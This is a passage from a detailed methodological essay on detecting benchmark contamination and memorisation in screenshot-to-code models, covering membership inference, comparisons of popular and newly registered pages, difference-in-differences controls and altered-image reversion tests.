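The results differ greatly between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection from which the 200 books came. But 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book lay within passages the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was 0.4%. The model could generate nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book when prompted with only the first few words of its opening chapter.

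This is another reason to be careful with DesignBench's figures. The average over hundreds of pages can be low even if the model has almost memorized a few of them, and those are likely to be the famous ones. Scores for individual pages would be much more informative.

### What the method would need for HTML

To use the books method on web pages, the tester needs archived copies of the code from before the model's training cutoff, because a home page may change every day while a novel's text stays the same for decades. Several versions would be better than one. The copies should also be in the form the model trained on, because many training pipelines clean or shorten the HTML first.

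HTML is also much more predictable than prose. Even in books, the only passages that passed the threshold in Cooper and colleagues' controls were publishers' boilerplate and widely copied quotations. With Phi 4, a model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, these included lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had memorised from other sources. On a web page, standard headers, code from popular libraries and analytics snippets could all pass the threshold even if the model hadn't memorised that particular site.

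Repetition within the page causes a different error. If the prompt ends halfway through the eleventh of twelve identical cards, the model can finish the card by copying the pattern from the prompt. The output could then pass the 0.1% threshold even if the model hasn't memorized any of the page. A tester should therefore run the method on recent pages built with the same tools, use those results to set the threshold, and discard any passage that also occurs on other sites. Unusual strings such as generated class names are the best evidence of memorization if they don't appear in the prompt.

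This test should leave out the screenshot, which would make the visible text more likely whether or not the model remembered it. Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue a text, but most screenshot-to-code systems are tuned to follow instructions. That tuning may make them less likely to continue a raw HTML file, so a low score would be weak evidence that nothing is stored.

### Membership inference

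Membership inference uses only a model's behavior on an item to infer whether the model was trained on that item. The model doesn't have to reproduce the item. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a membership inference detector, CGMIA, for programming benchmarks.

The detector learns from a shadow model, a stand-in for the target model. The testers fine-tune the shadow model on some of a benchmark's tasks and hold others back, so they know which tasks it was trained on. For each task, they collect five answers from the shadow model and record how similar each is to the official solution, how confident the model was and whether the code passes its tests. A classifier learns which patterns in these measurements distinguish the training tasks from the others. The testers then apply it to the target model, whose training data they treat as unknown.

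Zhao and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks and four small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They report AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random training item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CGMIA averaged between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the model. A detector that relied only on the model's confidence scored 0.18 to 0.58 lower.

The test conditions favoured the detector. The target models had trained on the leaked tasks 20 times in a final round of fine-tuning, which should leave much stronger traces than seeing a page once or twice in a huge crawl. Half of the items in the main test were also leaked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, average precision and recall were both 0.89, which implies the detector flagged about 11% of unseen items. If only 5% of a benchmark had leaked, the same error rates would mean that about 70% of the items it flagged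 were unseen.

In a test on a real leak, CGMIA identified over 65% of the 108 APPS benchmark tasks that earlier researchers had found in StarCoder-7B's training data. This is encouraging for larger amounts of text and code, but anyone using the detector would also need to know its false alarm rate on StarCoder-7B.

The classifier would be harder to apply to screenshots. A programming task doesn't contain its solution, so an answer that closely resembles the official one is suspicious. But a model can copy a screenshot closely without having memorized the site, so the classifier would have to rely on features of the code that the picture can't explain.

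### How pages and their code enter training data

Xiao and colleagues' second argument against copying is that the published descriptions of the open models' training data list captions, documents and plain text from the web, but no web HTML. Those descriptions seem to cover only the multimodal part of training. The models are built on text-only language models already trained on large amounts of code, and code collections commonly include HTML. The argument is even weaker for newer models, because developers now train on screenshots paired with their code.

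What a model could memorise depends on the kind of dataset it was trained on. C4, the source of Design2Code's pages, keeps each page's text and discards the HTML, so training on C4 alone could teach a model a site's wording but not its code. WebSight consists of up to about two million synthetic pages, depending on the version, written by a language model and rendered to make the screenshots. It contains no real sites to memorise, but it could easily teach a model web-design habits.

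WebCode2M is a more direct route. It has 2.56 million real pages, each with a screenshot, its code and layout information. Its creators simplified the code heavily, so a model that memorised it would reproduce the simplified version, and a comparison with the live site's code could miss the copying. DesignBench took its 120 plain HTML pages from this dataset, so a model trained on all of WebCode2M may have seen those test pages with their answers.

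*UI2Code^N* describes a model that learned from all of these kinds of data. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and Z.ai, collected about 10 million pairs of screenshots and HTML from the web and added WebCode2M and WebSight. In this stage of training, the model learned to predict a page's original code from its screenshot, and a single element's code from its position in the image. This rewards the model for reproducing the site's real code, including parts that aren't visible in the screenshot. The stage raised the model's Design2Code score from 9.0% to 53.3%, and later training raised it to 88.6%.

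Most of that first gain probably comes from learning the task, since a model that has hardly practised writing code from images will do badly on any page. The score doesn't measure how much of the gain came from familiar pages. The developers took the addresses for their crawl from Common Crawl, the public archive from which C4 was made, so their corpus and Design2Code draw on the same pool. A random selection of 10 million pages from an archive of a few billion would include one or two of Design2Code's 484. Real selections aren't random, but far more test pages than this would have to have leaked to explain a gain of 44 points.

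Famous sites may be over- or under-represented in the training data. The developers excluded pages that need a login and sites whose terms forbid crawling, which probably removed some of the best-known ones. But the later reinforcement learning used about 12,000 real examples from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on popular websites. The reward at that stage depended on how closely the rendered page resembled the screenshot, not the original code. Any memorization it caused would therefore be of the sites' appearance, which BLEU wouldn't detect.

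### What developers state about decontamination

Decontamination means removing test items and near-copies from the training data. UI2Code^N reports using hashes, which are short fingerprints of images, to remove near-duplicate screenshots. It also reports building its benchmarks independently of the training corpus, not training on benchmark samples, and keeping the reinforcement-learning data separate from the benchmarks.

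This is more than many developers disclose, but the statement doesn't make clear whether they compared the training screenshots with Design2Code's or only with one another, and it doesn't give the number of pages removed. Comparing images could also miss matches. Design2Code replaces photographs with placeholders, so its version of a page may have a quite different fingerprint from a screenshot of the live page. Searching for matching web addresses and text would also help.

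In *WebWorld*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to write interactive pages from text requests, using a browser to check each attempted repair. They test the models on 400 requests in the HTMLBench-400 benchmark. Their audit lists five things that don't overlap with the benchmark: the training items, the prompts for criticising pages, the test cases, the automated clicks and key presses used for checking, and the repair routines. They compared the requests by exact hash and by item number and found no matches.

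An outsider with both sets of data could repeat that comparison. The comparison can't find paraphrases, because changing one comma in a request changes its hash. It also covers only the data that Wu and colleagues added. Their models start from Qwen3.5, and the audit can't establish what data Alibaba used to train it.

Their main comparison partly avoids this problem. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 when trained on repairs that the browser had verified and 47.4 when trained on ordinary HTML. Both versions started from the same base model, so any leaked items in its training data should have helped both. The 5.3-point difference is therefore more trustworthy than the score of 52.7. Screenshot-to-code developers could report such a comparison even when they can't inspect their base model's data.

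### What outsiders can check for closed models

Closed models are much harder to test. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google offer token probabilities through some of their interfaces, which is enough to measure how confident a model was in its own output. But the books method needs the probability of text the tester supplies. Without that, a tester has to give the model the start of a page's code and sample continuations, and a passage at the 0.1% threshold would appear about once in a thousand attempts.

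Common Crawl, a public web archive, has a searchable index, so anyone can check whether it captured a page before a model's training data ended. A match shows that the page was available, but not that the lab that trained the model used it. Site operators can also check their server logs for visits from the labs' crawlers, though a lab could have got the page from someone else.

Site owners can also put a long random string in the page's code, where no screenshot would show it, and later ask new models to rebuild or continue the page. If a model reproduces the string, it has almost certainly trained on that code or a copy of it. If it doesn't, it may still have seen the page. A data pipeline may have removed the string, the model may not have memorised it, or the model may have learned the design only from screenshots.

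## Comparing popular sites with pages the model cannot have seen

A model cannot remember a page that went online after its training data ended. If it copies popular sites better than it copies these newer pages, memory is one possible reason. But popular pages and new pages differ in many ways besides age, so there are many other possible reasons, and most of the work in this kind of test is ruling them out.

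### The Snap2Code test

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced LayoutCoder in *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information*. The system cuts a screenshot into blocks, has a multimodal model write code for each block and joins the pieces with a fixed algorithm. To compare how it did on popular and unfamiliar pages, they built Snap2Code, a benchmark with 250 pages from the 500 most visited websites and 100 pages from domains registered in the month before 3 January 2025.

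They also looked up when the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had first saved each new page, and made sure that every date fell after 7 August 2024. This second check is useful because a lapsed domain can be registered again, so a "new" domain may have an old site in the archive. The models were the GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version of June 2024. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) lists documented training cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and April 2024 for Claude, so the pages were first archived at least three months after the models' training data ended.

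Each of the two models received three prompts: a direct request, one that asked for reasoning first, and one that had the model revise its first attempt. The table shows the CLIP scores. Wu, Gao and colleagues published only the scores, and the gaps are the differences between them.

| Model and prompt | Popular pages | New pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 71.37 | 68.11 | +3.26 |
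| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 71.22 | 70.26 | +0.96 |
| GPT-4o, revising | 71.19 | 70.56 | +0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 70.77 | 71.35 | −0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 71.66 | 73.38 | −1.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revising | 71.96 | 71.51 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 66.64 | 66.65 | −0.01 |
| WebSight VLM-8B | 70.41 | 66.86 | +3.55 |
| pix2code | 68.36 | 64.79 | +3.57 |

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o scores 3.26 points higher on popular pages than on new ones, which looks like a sign of memory. The gap nearly disappears with the other prompts because the score on new pages rises by more than two points while the score on popular pages hardly changes. Memory could still explain this if it already helped the model on popular pages in the same way that the better prompts helped it on new ones. The pattern could also be due to chance.

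These averages have no published margin of error, but another figure in the paper allows a rough estimate. About a quarter of Claude's revised copies of popular pages scored close to 80 or higher, against an average of 72. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 12 points, and the gap between the average scores for 250 popular pages and 100 new ones has a standard error of about 1.4. A different sample of pages could therefore move any one gap by nearly 3 points in either direction. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4 points here.

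Both commercial models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. Anyone who repeats the test on a current model will also need new domains, because the 100 "unseen" pages have been online for almost two years and may be in recent training data.

### Popular pages are five times as big

The median popular page in Snap2Code has 1,118 HTML tags, and the median new page has 214. The other measures differ in the same way.

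| Median | Popular pages | New pages | Design2Code sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tags | 1,118 | 214 | 134 |
| Length of the HTML in tokens | 3,107 | 585 | 571 |
| Height divided by width | 2.79 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

At the researchers' width of 1,512 pixels, the median popular page is about 4,200 pixels tall and the median new page about 1,450. A model has more to read and write when a page is longer, and GPT-4o and Claude could write at most 4,096 tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues also show an example in which GPT-4o declined to rebuild a complex page and wrote simplified code instead. These problems should lower the scores on popular pages and could hide a benefit from memory.

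CLIP may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The version they used takes images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so a page 4,200 pixels tall loses nearly all its fine detail before the comparison starts. Two long, busy pages may then score as similar even if few of their parts match.

Human raters scored Claude's copies of popular pages lower on average than its copies of new ones. Four people with experience in software or design rated the revised copies from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Visual fidelity averaged 1.64 on popular pages and 1.78 on new ones, and content match averaged 1.86 and 2.33, respectively. The raters scored only 50 popular and 20 new pages, so the differences are uncertain. CLIP scores for the same model and prompt were slightly higher on popular pages, so the direction of the gap also depends on the measure.

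### How little of the CLIP scale is in use

pix2code dates from 2017. It joins a small image network to a small text network, works only on simple interfaces and can draw five types of component. On pages like YouTube's or Amazon's it can't produce anything that a person would call a copy. Yet it scored 68.36 on the popular pages, three points below GPT-4o with the direct prompt.

That leaves CLIP little room to distinguish good copies from bad ones. GPT-4o's scores on popular and new pages differ by 3.26 points, more than the 3.01 points between GPT-4o and a model seven years older on popular pages. Claude's copies, which people rated between "poor" and "marginal", scored 72. A CLIP score in the high sixties seems to show little more than that both images are web pages. A test of memory should use measures with a lower floor, such as Design2Code's block-match, and report CLIP only alongside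 them.

### Subtracting a control's gap

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to deal with two groups that were never alike. The tester measures the same gap for a control that can't have memorised either group, and subtracts it:

$$\text{DiD} = (M_{\text{popular}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{popular}} - C_{\text{new}})$$

Here $M$ is the average score of the model under test and $C$ is the control's average score. If popular pages simply get higher CLIP scores, both models' scores should rise and the effect should cancel.

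pix2code looks like a good control at first. According to Wu, Gao and colleagues, it and WebSight VLM-8B trained mainly on synthetic pages, so pix2code at least should have no memory of any famous site. WebSight VLM-8B is less certain because it is a general vision-language model with extra training on synthetic pages, and real sites may have been in its earlier training data.

Wu, Gao and colleagues don't do this calculation, but their table has the numbers needed for it. pix2code's gap is 3.57, so the result for GPT-4o with the direct prompt is 3.26 − 3.57 = −0.31. The results are −2.61 and −2.94 for GPT-4o's other two prompts, and −4.15, −5.29 and −3.12 for Claude's three. WebSight VLM-8B's gap is almost the same as pix2code's, so using it instead gives nearly identical results.

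So the one gap that looked like memory is no bigger than the gap for a model that can't remember the sites. But the calculation doesn't show that GPT-4o and Claude had no memory of the sites. Five of the six results are clearly below zero, and it is hard to see how having seen a site could make a model three to five points worse at copying it. Something else must be affecting the results, most likely page size. A capable model's score can fall a lot when a page gets longer, while pix2code does badly on pages of any length.

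Another comparison from the same table shows that the estimated effect of memory depends heavily on which model is the control. Wu, Gao and colleagues also ran the models on 250 Design2Code pages, which are older than the models and closer in size to the new pages. Claude with the direct prompt scored 10.55 points higher on these than on the new pages. Subtracting pix2code's gap of 3.45 leaves Claude with 7.10 points of apparent memory, while subtracting WebSight VLM-8B's gap of 9.54 leaves 1.01. The same change of control moves GPT-4o from +4.01 to −2.08. Design2Code's image placeholders make its pages easier for any model that can draw a page properly. pix2code can't benefit from this, so using it as the control makes higher scores on easier pages look like memory.

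### What the overlap in code adds

Snap2Code also reports BLEU and, unlike DesignBench, provides a baseline from unseen pages. If models were reproducing the code of famous sites from memory, their output should overlap more with the original code on popular pages than on new ones. With the direct prompt, it overlapped less. GPT-4o scored 0.97 out of 100 on popular pages and 1.34 on new ones, while Claude scored 1.29 and 2.11.

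These figures make long recitations unlikely but can't rule out short ones, because BLEU's brevity penalty falls mostly on the longer popular pages. Subtracting a control model's change in score doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the control. pix2code's BLEU falls from 2.47 on new pages to 1.16 on popular ones, so subtracting its change would give GPT-4o a gain of 0.94 on popular sites. WebSight VLM-8B scores about the same on both groups, and using it instead would give GPT-4o a loss of 0.39.

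LayoutCoder is an exception, scoring 26.07 on popular pages and 6.46 on new ones. Memorized code is an unlikely cause of this gap, since the models scored only 1 or 2 on the same popular pages without LayoutCoder, and LayoutCoder gives its model only cropped pieces of the page. The gap may instead arise because its algorithm wraps these pieces in many nested containers, which are also common on large sites.

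The way the researchers prepared the code may have exaggerated that match. They report an average of 625 tokens for their Design2Code pages, or about four per tag, only 2% of Si and colleagues' average for the full pages. The shorter count probably leaves out the text and styles. If the BLEU calculation did too, it mostly compared the nesting of tags. Differences in preparation would also explain why GPT-4o's BLEU score was roughly ten times as high in DesignBench. The two sets of BLEU scores shouldn't be compared directly.

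### When a control fails

Researchers who test language models as forecasters have much the same problem. They often backtest a model, which means asking it to predict past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The model may just remember the outcome, so researchers usually compare its scores on events before and after its training cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie ran this type of check on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which an auditor would normally read as leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to models' legitimate knowledge of the period close to their cutoff, which goes stale afterwards. They also prove that scores and dates alone can't separate this effect from memory, however many questions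 the test has.

Web design also changes over time. A model whose training data ended in 2024 has seen few pages in the style of 2026, so it may do worse on new pages even if it has not memorised any old ones.

Zhang and Stadie's conditions for a valid control carry over directly. Write $m$ for the points that the tested model gains from memory, and $h$ for the gap that a model would show without any memory. The tested model's gap is $h_M + m$ and the control's is $h_C$, so

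$$\text{DiD} = m + (h_M - h_C)$$

The result equals $m$ only if $h_M = h_C$. The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, because a constant difference in ability cancels out. But its score has to change between the two groups of pages by the same amount as the tested model's would without memory. This condition probably fails with pix2code, which hides memory when the popular pages are harder than the new ones and creates the appearance of memory when they are easier.

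Zhang and Stadie demonstrate the second error on purpose. They estimated leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, in units of improvement in squared error over a crowd's forecast. With GPT-5 as the control, the estimate was +0.020, which was not significantly different from zero. With the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, it rose to +0.055.

Even GPT-5 was a flawed control. The researchers had chosen it before looking at any leakage estimate, because its scores over time were closer to Qwen3.5's than Gemini 3.1 Pro's were. They then compared GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 on questions settled after Qwen3.5's release in February 2026, whose answers neither model could have memorised. If the two were well matched, the difference between their scores should have stayed constant, but Qwen3.5 lost about 0.015 per month relative to GPT-5.

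A decline like this makes Qwen3.5 look better on the older questions than it should, which inflates the leakage estimate. The estimate was still not significant, so the finding of no detectable leakage stands if the trend was also downward in the earlier period. An upward trend could have hidden real leakage. Either way, the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.098.

A similar check for web pages would use only new pages, split into large and small ones. If the tested model's lead over the control differs between the two groups, the control isn't suitable for comparing large popular pages with small new ones. Snap2Code's 100 new pages are probably too few for this check.

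### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Sorting pages by date also lets a tester work without a perfect control. The model's ability to rebuild a page from a screenshot should change gradually with the page's age, but its memory should stop at the training cutoff. A sudden drop in score at that date therefore suggests that memory helped with the earlier pages.

Zhang and Stadie found such drops in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known release dates. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points just after its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points after its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the analysis separately for easy, medium and hard problems, GPT-4o's result remained significant, but Claude's became borderline.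 Snap2Code used the same version of GPT-4o, so the lack of a clear result there doesn't mean that these models were free of contamination in general.

For websites, the tester would collect several hundred ordinary pages that went online within a few months before or after the cutoff, since design fashions hardly change in that time. Few sites become famous in any half-year, so this test would reveal contamination by ordinary pages but not memory of famous sites like YouTube. Crawlers may also take months to pick up a new page, which would make the drop in scores at the cutoff less sharp.

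### What makes a page truly held out

A page on a new domain may still closely resemble pages the model has already seen. Thousands of sites may use the same commercial theme with different text and photographs, and a model that has seen the theme often enough will know much of the layout. A company may also move its existing site to a new address. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) used image search to look for benchmark pictures in the datasets that models train on. Identical pictures usually made up less than 3% of a benchmark and near-identical ones up to 7%. The rate could well be higher for web pages because so many of them start from a template.

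The Wayback Machine records when it first saved a page, which may be long after the page went online. The delay could be months for a small site with few links pointing to it. The domain's registration date helps, since a page can't have been at an address before anyone owned it.

Published cutoffs are approximate, and developers may fine-tune a model on newer material after its main training. A model with web access can look the page up, so the tester has to turn web access off. Developers who hold the training data can rely less on dates. In the WebWorld audit, for instance, Wu and colleagues also report that no rendered page or screenshot from their test set went into the data they built.

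The "seen" label is less reliable than the "unseen" one. Snap2Code labels popular pages as seen because the sites get a lot of visitors, but nobody checked whether the pages were in the models' training data. Every popular page the model never saw pulls the average gap towards zero. One remedy is to split the popular sites by their results on the name-only test described earlier. If memory causes the gap, the gap should be widest for the sites the model can draw from their names.

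Redesigns can hide a model's memory of a site in this comparison too. GPT-4o's training data ended more than a year before the Snap2Code team collected the new domains. If the team captured the popular pages at about the same time, some of those sites had probably changed since the training data ended. The tester should analyse redesigned sites separately.

### Matching the pages

Even a good control works better when the two groups of pages are alike to begin with. A tester could match them as follows.

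1. Take the latest cutoff among all the models, including the control, and add a few months. Keep only new pages whose registration and first archive date both come after that.
2. Collect far more new pages than the test needs, because most of them will be too small to match anything on a popular site.
3. Capture both groups in the same browser at the same width, and crop them to the same height. Cropping to the first screen removes much of the difference in size at once.
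4. Count the visible elements in each crop and measure text density, the share of the image that text covers. Note the type of page (shop, video grid, login form) and the theme or site builder if the code reveals it.
5. Within each type, pair every popular page $i$ with the new page $j$ that has the smallest distance

$$d(i,j)=\left(\frac{\ln T_i-\ln T_j}{s_T}\right)^2+\left(\frac{D_i-D_j}{s_D}\right)^2$$

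where $T$ is the number of elements, $D$ is text density, and $s_T$ and $s_D$ are the standard deviations of $\ln T$ and $D$. The logarithm treats 200 against 400 elements as the same mismatch as 1,000 against 2,000. Popular pages without a close partner should be dropped, and the report should give their number.

6. Search older pages for near-copies of each new page, especially pages made with the same theme, and replace any new page that has one.
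7. Compare the medians of the two groups again before looking at any scores.

Snap2Code's full pages couldn't be matched well this way because its largest new page has only 1,888 tags, while its popular pages average 1,468 and go up to 15,671.

Matching on these measures still leaves a difference in quality. Professional teams design most popular sites, while many new domains belong to small businesses or hold little more than an announcement. New pages from established companies, such as a site for a product launched after the cutoff, would be a closer match. But the model may know the company's general style, so a small gap between popular sites and these pages wouldn't rule out memory.

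### Other sources of new pages

*Image2Struct* (Somerville Roberts, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses sites from GitHub Pages, a service that publishes websites from code repositories, instead of newly registered domains. An automatic program collected 900 pages uploaded in January and February 2024, with at most 40 test items from any one day. It took only projects of up to 100 kilobytes and captured the first screen of each, so the pages vary much less in size than Snap2Code's. The program can fetch a new batch at any time, but every model then has to be run again for the scores to be comparable.

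An upload date doesn't show when someone designed the page. A student could upload a copy of an old tutorial project in January 2024, and the duplicate check in *Image2Struct* would miss the older original because it compares the collected images only with one another. Newer models may also have trained on the uploads. *Image2Struct* notes that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out after the data collection. Claude's training cutoff of April 2024 is later than the uploads, so the pages could have entered its training data within months. Claude had the highest image similarity on web pages, 0.724 against 0.710 for GPT-4o, but a lead that small isn't evidence of memorization.

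Inventing the pages avoids the problem of dates. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can rebuild a page from a screen recording. They started with recordings of real sites from design galleries and had a model describe each one. Other models then rewrote each description for a different industry, with new text, colours and brand names, but kept the layout and animations. Five models each wrote a page from the new description, and a judge model picked the best. This produced 175 test pages.

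No model can have memorised the text or brand of these pages. Their layouts could be familiar because they come from real and much-admired sites, although the descriptions pass on only the general structure and no exact measurements. A bigger concern is that four of the five models that wrote the pages also appear in the results, and each may find pages written in its own style easier to rebuild. Kimi K2.5 wrote some of the pages, was one of the models tested and served as the judge. It came first with 79.14 points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.49. The judge's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the lead could be noise even without any bias.

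Open-source applications give more realistic pages but less protection against memorisation. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 applications chosen from 4,254 GitHub projects. Reviewers removed repeated starter projects and near-identical templates so that one template wouldn't count many times. The models receive only screenshots, without the project's name, address or code, which removes the easiest cues for recognising a project. These steps don't make the projects new to the models. The researchers accept only projects with permissive licences, which are also the ones AI developers can most freely use as training data. Using them as held-out pages would require checking the date of each project.

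*UI2App* scores hidden behaviour that can reveal memorised code, such as whether a shopping cart keeps its contents when the user changes pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best visual score, 73.2 out of 100, but scored only 8.1 for behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best behaviour score, 36.8. These low behaviour scores make it unlikely that the models were reproducing whole applications from memory, though they could still have remembered what some of them looked like.

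## Altering a familiar page and seeing which version the model draws

Matching can't remove every difference between popular pages and new ones. A tester can avoid most of this problem by comparing a page with an altered copy that changes one detail the model may remember. Suppose a video site has always had its search box at the top centre, and the copy has it at the bottom left. A model that works from the copy's screenshot will draw the box at the bottom left. If it draws the box at the top centre, it got that position from somewhere other than the screenshot.

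Rebuilding a familiar page from memory or from the screenshot would give the same result if the page were unaltered, but altering it makes the two results differ, so the output shows which source the model used.

### Three outcomes and the reversion rate

The tester sorts each altered detail into one of three classes:

- The model drew it as shown in the screenshot.
- The model drew it in its familiar form.
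- The model got it wrong in another way, for example by leaving it out.

Only the familiar form points to prior knowledge. A model that reads images badly or writes poor layout code will also make mistakes, but it has no particular reason to make the one mistake that restores the original page. If $S$, $F$ and $O$ are the numbers of details drawn as shown, in the familiar form and wrong in another way,

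$$\text{reversion rate} = \frac{F}{S+F+O}$$

With made-up counts of 150, 30 and 20, the reversion rate is 15%. An ordinary accuracy score would be 75% and would treat all 50 mistakes alike.

Reverting to the familiar version is stronger evidence of memory when the model could have made many other mistakes. If the tester moves a logo from the left corner to the right, almost any mistake will put it back on the left. A menu of six items has 720 possible orders, so if a model scrambled the items at random, only about one in 719 errors would restore the familiar order. Real mistakes aren't that random, but a restored menu is still much less likely to be an accident than a restored logo.

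The reversion rate alone can't distinguish memory of a specific site from general web-design habits. A low rate doesn't rule out memory either, because a model that remembers the original page can still copy the altered one when the screenshot is sharp.

### Four stripes on an Adidas logo

Most of the evidence for this kind of test comes from asking models questions about pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered well-known subjects and asked models to count the part that had changed. Their images include an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, dogs with five legs, flags with an extra star and Sudoku grids with a missing row. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

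Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly in a first check that they knew the subjects. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version.

The table gives the averages for six of the seven tasks. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100.

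| Altered subject | Correct | Familiar answer | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 1.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 4.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 34.1% |

The seventh task, on optical illusions, inflates the overall average because half of its images are unaltered illusions, for which the well-known answer is right. Counting only the altered illusions, where accuracy was 23.74%, would lower the average for all seven tasks to about 13%.

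The patterned grids are a useful comparison because Vo and colleagues invented them, so a model can't remember them. The "familiar" answer for a grid is instead the one that fits the neighbouring cells. Models often gave that answer, but they also made many other mistakes. On the five well-known subjects, nearly every mistake was the familiar answer.

### CounterCount

Vo and colleagues used only a few types of subject, and some of their questions required counting to a fairly high number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, mostly with small counts. Each pair has an ordinary image and a copy with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones.

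The models gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their mistakes were the familiar count. Random mistakes would have matched it only a third of the time, because the questions were multiple choice and the familiar count was always one of the three wrong options. When the models had to write the number themselves, about 74% of their mistakes were still the familiar count.

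People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the alterations were easy to see. Both scores use the majority answer of 25 people per image, and one person alone would probably do a little worse.

Models missed removals much more often than additions. They gave the familiar count for 64–67% of images with a part removed and for 22–36% of those with a part added. A website test should therefore include both kinds of change and report them separately. Otherwise, a tester who mostly deletes page elements will find a higher reversion rate than one who mostly adds them.

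### What brings out the familiar answer

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of the lost familiar answers became correct, and the rest became other mistakes, which rose from 7% to 27% of all answers. The backgrounds seem to prompt the familiar answer, but the models still count poorly without them.

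Alzahrani and colleagues got a smaller effect by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The subject was often still recognizable after blurring. A feathered leg, for example, is enough to identify a bird.

The effect of naming the subject is less clear. Vo and colleagues wrote names such as "Adidas" above the pictures, and accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Putting the name in the question lowered the average for two models by 4.75 points, mostly because of the chess pieces. But Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no change when they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, which may be because their pictures already made the subject obvious. For a website, it is safest to leave the site's name out of the main prompt and add it in a second run.

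The share of the picture a logo takes up may also matter. Accuracy was 17.57% for altered logos on shoes but only 0.44% for those on cars, where the logo takes up much less of the picture. Enlarging the whole image from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy by less than three percentage points. A small logo on a web page is closer in relative size to the logo on a car.

### Whether the models see the change

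A model might give the familiar answer because it doesn't detect the alteration, or because it detects it but doesn't use it. Vo and colleagues examined this in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's vision component to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language component was right 89.08% of the time. The model's own answers were right 49.71% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

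So the information reached the end of the model, but the model hardly used it in its answers. This is good evidence for that one model, but its language component has only half a billion parameters. It also scored just 65.52% when telling four plain rectangles from five, so part of its trouble is with counting.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. In two open models, the parts to be counted got 35.2% and 19.6% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Raising that attention in 14 open models improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, which is an upper estimate because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. The gain supports the idea that models underuse the image, but it closes little of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images.

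### Newer models

GPT-5 scored 30.72% on Vo and colleagues' test, well above the original five models. Most of its advantage came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, but it scored only 4.76% on animals. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark. That figure may include yes/no questions as well as counting, but the original five models averaged only 25% on the yes/no questions, so most of the improvement is probably real.

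Other recent results are worse. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did better on the altered images, with 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the models without reasoning by default. Turning it on raised the average by 3.8 points for the four open models they tried, so it might also help Sonnet 5 somewhat.

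Lan and colleagues also built a benchmark, on which six models from 2026 averaged 22.6%. The researchers discarded candidate questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, so this score doesn't show how often current models fail. A tester who picks website alterations by trying them on a model first will inflate the reversion rate in the same way.

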